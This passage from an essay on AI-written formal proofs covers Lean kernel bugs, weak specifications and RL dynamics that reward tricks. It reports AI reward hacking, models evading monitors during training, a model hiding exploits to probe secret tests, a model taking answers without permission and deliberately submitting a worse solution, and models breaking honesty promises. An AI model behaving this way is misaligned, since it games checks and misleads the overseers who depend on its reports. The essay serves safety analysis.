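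People can repair a checker, though, and may be able to build one without gaps. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he created con-leche, the verified Lean kernel, in response to the bugs of the summer. If its correctness proof and the software it depends on are right, the first premise fails for this kernel. The premise still holds for specifications, since no kernel checks whether a formal statement matches what somebody meant.

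Exploiting a weak specification takes hardly any ability. In Tan's Dafny experiment, an AI model with only 7 billion parameters passed one task with a program that always returns 0. Exploiting a kernel bug takes more skill, but AI models now have it. De Moura reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that an OpenAI system specialized in cybersecurity found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel after the false Collatz disproof. The independent kernel nanoda caught all of them.

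In these cases people had asked for bugs, so the results show what AI models can do, but not what they do when someone asks them for a proof.

### When a trick costs less than the task

Returning 0 is easier than solving a programming problem. Kernel exploits are harder to compare with honest work, because most of the effort goes into finding the bug. Suppose finding it takes as much computing as 1,000 honest proofs, and each later use takes almost none. The exploit then saves computing after about 1,000 tasks, provided nobody fixes the bug first. On a famous open problem, it might save computing the first time. If the task is impossible, like the textbook exercise that asked for a square between 4 and 8, a trick is the only way to pass.

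Valid proofs are getting easier to produce. AI models have written complete Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and, in November 2026, of the Riemann hypothesis. Exploits are getting harder, since developers keep fixing bugs and, according to Breitner, the Lean Kernel Arena now has 36 checkers. For most theorems that an AI model can prove, a valid proof is probably already easier to produce than an invalid one that several up-to-date kernels accept. This trend helps much less with weak specifications, because a one-line program is still the easiest way to meet them.

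### What training can reinforce

Reinforcement learning can only reward what the AI model tries. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies a game in which a familiar key usually works but a hammer is sometimes the better choice. In most settings, training taught the model to switch to the hammer when it was the better choice, and closed 74–95% of the gap to the best possible strategy. But when the model rarely tried the hammer at the start, training cut the hammer's already small probability by between a quarter and a half, because the model kept being rewarded for using the key and had almost no chance to be rewarded for using the hammer.

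*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this into a formula for Group Relative Policy Optimization, the training method that compares several attempts at the same task. If a behavior occurs in a fraction *π* of attempts and these have an average advantage of *Ā*, then each batch of training changes the behavior's log-weight (roughly, the logarithm of how strongly the AI model favors it) by

Δ*θ* = *k* · *π* · *Ā*

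where *k* is a constant of the training setup. A related equation for the reward, with *k* fitted on a single run, predicted the gains in 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

An accepted trick gets the same advantage as an honest proof of the same task, so only *π* differs. On an easy task, the AI model might find an honest proof in 30% of its attempts and a trick in 0.1%. The honest proof then gains log-weight 300 times as fast, and the trick dies out. On a hard task, tricks may be more common than honest proofs, in which case they gain log-weight faster. Tricks should therefore spread mainly on tasks that the AI model can rarely solve honestly, though a trick that never occurs gains no log-weight. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the same pattern for traits that merely accompany high rewards. They become more common during training, but only if they appear in some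 attempts.

This counts against the fourth premise for kernel exploits, which require a long series of unusual steps that an AI model is unlikely to take by chance. It also fits with Breitner not yet having seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless somebody asked it to, only publicity stunts in which people made it look that way. DeepSeek's prover is a partial counterexample. Nobody asked it to pass off unfinished proofs as complete, but the flaw it used was outside the kernel.

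If training on many small tasks rewards an AI model for working out what the checker will accept, that could become a general habit. On a hard theorem, the habit could lead the model to search the kernel for bugs to exploit, as OpenAI's system did when asked to, but nobody has shown that training has this effect.

### The share of accepted outputs that are wrong

Suppose each attempt at a task is right with probability *h*. The checker always accepts right attempts, and it accepts wrong ones with probability *e*. An attempt is then right and accepted with probability *h*, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − *h*)*e*. Among accepted outputs, the share that is wrong is

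(1 − *h*)*e* / (*h* + (1 − *h*)*e*)

With *e* = 0.001, the checker stops 999 of 1,000 wrong attempts. If *h* is 0.3, the formula gives 0.0007 / 0.3007, so about 0.2% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If *h* is one in a million, about 99.9% are wrong.

| Chance that an attempt is right | *e* = 0.00001 | *e* = 0.001 | *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002% | 0.2% | 19% |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% |
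| 0.001 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.000001 | 91% | 99.9% | 99.999% |

About half of the accepted outputs are wrong when *h* and *e* are equal. Acceptance always multiplies the odds that an attempt is right by 1/*e*, which is 1,000 in the middle column. If the odds start at one in a million, acceptance raises them only to one in a thousand. The verdict is therefore least informative for tasks the model can hardly do, which are often the ones where people most want a machine-checked answer. If the statement is false, *h* is 0 and every accepted proof is wrong, however good the checker is.

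More attempts do not change the share for a single task if the attempts are independent and the search stops at the first accepted output. They do make the checker more likely to accept something. With *h* at one in a million and *e* at 0.001, a search of 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of producing an accepted output, but only a 0.1% chance of containing a right one.

A search over a set of tasks solves the easy ones early, so the additional successes from a longer search come from tasks with a low *h*. This probably explains why most of the extra Putnam solutions that DeepSeek's prover found with more independent attempts were false.

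Training can change both *e* and *h*. If it raises *e* from 0.001 to 0.1 and leaves *h* at 0.3, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 0.2% to 19%. If it raises *e* by the same amount but also raises *h* from 0.001 to 0.3, that share falls from 50% to 19%, so the AI model's accepted work becomes more reliable even though the model cheats more often. A repair that lowers *e* from 0.001 to 0.00001 reduces the share from 50% to 1% when *h* is 0.001. But when *h* is 0.000001, 91% of accepted outputs are still wrong after the repair.

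The value of *e* depends on which wrong attempts the AI model makes as well as on the checker, though the formula doesn't show this. The same kernel can have an *e* of practically zero for an AI model that makes honest mistakes and a high *e* for one that uses a working exploit. A repair may help only until the AI model finds another exploit.

Nobody knows *h* or *e* for a single surprising proof, but people can still reduce *e* by running more checkers on the file. Lean users turned to con-leche when the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared.

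### Review after acceptance

Suppose a reviewer catches a fraction *d* of the wrong outputs that the checker accepted and never rejects a right one. The *e* in the formula then becomes *e*(1 − *d*). With *h* and *e* both at 0.001, a reviewer who catches 90% of the wrong outputs reduces the share of outputs that are wrong from 50% to about 9%.

That assumes *d* stays the same. Hu, Ward and colleagues explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (2026) why it may fall when the review is part of training. Developers often use a monitor to flag cheating and reduce the reward when it is flagged. Cheating that the monitor recognizes becomes rarer, but cheating that it misses still earns the full reward, so the AI model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor does not detect. A monitor that worked well at the start of training may miss nearly all the cheating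 by the end.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) describes an alternative called GRAFT, which leaves the reward unchanged. When the monitor flags an attempt to cheat, training changes only a separate set of parameters, which the developers later remove. In the paper's experiments, removing these parameters could also prevent cheating that the monitor had missed. The experiments used simple monitors and small models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters.

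Developers can also keep some reviewers out of training. The AI model then gets no reward for fooling them, so the fifth premise is much less likely to hold. This protection weakens if the developers keep adjusting the training until those reviewers stop finding problems.

### Accidents, reward-seeking and deliberate flaws

Discussions of AI models that "fool the verifier" often mix three kinds of failure.

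Accidental errors are the most common. The AI model attempts the task but gets something wrong, and the checker happens to miss it. The vericoding solutions with faulty specifications were probably of this kind. For these errors, *e* is the share of ordinary mistakes that the checker misses, and the AI model does nothing to increase it.

An AI model that seeks reward tries to get the checker to accept its artifact. Once the checker does, the model has no reason to make the program either useful or harmful. The result is often crude, and anyone who reads the program that returns 0 can see the problem. The model has a reason to disguise a trick only if it expects a reviewer to affect the reward.

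A deliberate flaw serves some goal beyond getting the program accepted. The program meets its specification but also does something harmful that the specification doesn't mention. Even a perfect checker accepts such a program, because the theorem is true. For these flaws *e* is 1, and the formula gives 1 − *h*, the share of programs that are flawed before any check. If an AI model puts such a flaw in one program in 100, one in 100 of its verified programs has it too.

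There appears to be no documented case of an AI model doing this to verified software on its own initiative. Demonstrations that Symbolic Software's staff wrote for hax show that it is possible. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect plain reward-seeking rather than a hidden long-term goal. A model with such a goal also needs reasoning about when to stop seeking reward, and that reasoning may fade if training never uses it. This is an argument about what training favors, and nobody has tested it on AI models that write proofs.

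A single bad output rarely shows which kind of failure produced it. A missing requirement looks the same whether the AI model overlooked it, left it out after recognizing that the checker would not notice, or was aiming to remove it.

### Evidence on reward-seeking

A helpful AI model and a reward-seeking one behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separate the two by changing what the model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learns that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learns the reverse. The model is seeking reward to the extent that the copies' behavior differs in line with what each was taught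 the grader rewards.

The documents have to contrast the two. When earlier versions described only one party's preference, the AI model tended to attribute that preference to everyone else.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run without safety training. In one test, the AI model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. It did so at these rates:

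| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The team also used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law, but their choices between those other parties changed little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points.

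Højmark and colleagues also collect cases from other AI models. During an evaluation by METR, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests. One of Anthropic's Mythos models obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. That is direct evidence for the fifth premise, though not from formal verification.

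The measurements apply only to coding tasks and to versions of o3 that OpenAI never released. Some AI models recognized the setup as a test and chose the answer they thought the testers wanted. The method also cannot distinguish a model that seeks reward for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else, so it does not separate reward-seeking from the beginnings of deliberate sabotage.

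In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result and found no such effect. The test used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. This was a course project on one model and does not refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seekers.

Theory offers one possible explanation. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model in which reward-seeking can start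 out very rare and still prevail if the tasks are diverse enough.

A trick with Dafny's `assume` earns rewards only on Dafny tasks, whereas the habit of working out what the grader accepts can earn them in Dafny, in Lean and on ordinary tests. An AI model trained on all of these would therefore be more likely to learn this general habit than one trained on Dafny alone. This is a prediction, because none of the experiments on reward-seeking used a proof checker as the grader.

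### A bet on 48 hours of expert attention

In 2026, Max von Hippel, who works on formal methods and computer security, made a bet with a Lean programmer at the Mathlib Initiative. The stake is $256, which the loser pays to a charity of the winner's choice. Von Hippel wins if all of the following happen within a year:

- Somebody publishes an AI-generated Lean proof of a supposedly significant result, and it passes Comparator, Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs.
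- At least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining and discussing it.
- It still takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed, either because the formal statement is subtly wrong or because the proof exploits a bug.

Von Hippel argues that companies are under great pressure to train AI models on tasks a machine can grade, that theorem proving is the best such task, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. He thinks models may already have exploited bugs in Lean, since it is unclear whether OpenAI found all the Lean bugs it reported by looking for them or came across some when its models cheated. His work in security has also made him doubt that any system is safe. Attackers have even exploited the physics of memory chips, which no proof about a program covers.

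His opponent agrees with much of this. He expects people to find more soundness bugs and AI models to exploit them, but doubts that a false proof would survive expert attention for long. Lean lets programmers inspect every stage between the source text and the finished proof, and an exploit that gets past the kernel usually looks wrong when inspected another way. For example, when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz file back out as ordinary Lean text, Lean reports an error before the definition reaches the kernel. Code that interferes with Lean's workings also has to call certain unusual functions, which a text search can find.

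As of early December 2026, no proof appears to have met the terms. The widely discussed AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not qualify because it is correct. Von Hippel does not count the Collatz file because anyone who reviewed it could discover the cheating.

The outcome of the bet will be weaker evidence about AI models than the two bettors suggest. Von Hippel would win if an honest mistranslation took three days to find, or if a person carried out a hoax by telling an AI model to cheat, so his win would not necessarily be a sign of serious misalignment, as both bettors agree it would be. If he loses, false proofs may still have got through, because a flaw that nobody discovers during the year does not count.

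### Inert files and millions of lines

The Lean programmer also argues that an AI model, however clever, has a limited number of places to hide something in the data file the experts would inspect. The file, which Comparator exports, cannot run code, conceal any of its contents or change during the inspection, and it can contain only the few kinds of expression that Lean has. People can also load it into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it with any tool they like.

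But a finite file can still be far too long to read. At one minute per line, one person would need more than 100 working years to read Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project, ran out of memory trying to compile it, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) mentions a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code, whose founder speaks of the next trillion lines. The Lean programmer concedes that a small exploit is easy to find in a small file, but that a very large file is a different matter.

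A proof's length matters less for kernel exploits than it seems, because kernels and inspection tools can go through all of it without anyone having to read it. A tool that looks for malformed definitions works as well on the last million lines as on the first. An exploit would have to go undetected by every tool anyone tries, and people can keep trying new ones for years.

Those tools do not help much with a wrong formal statement, because it is ordinary Lean code. Somebody has to read the definitions and know what they should mean. The company Axiom's recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups (the basic building blocks of all finite groups) shows how much work that can be. According to Xena, the file with the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Reading these at a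 minute per line would take about 93 hours. Two experts splitting the work would each need about 47 hours without a break, just under the bet's 48-hour limit.

As of November, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof does rule out many mistakes. If the definition of one sporadic group described a different group, the real one would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and could have no valid proof. But the proof does not rule out a definition that is slightly too broad, because the theorem would still be true.
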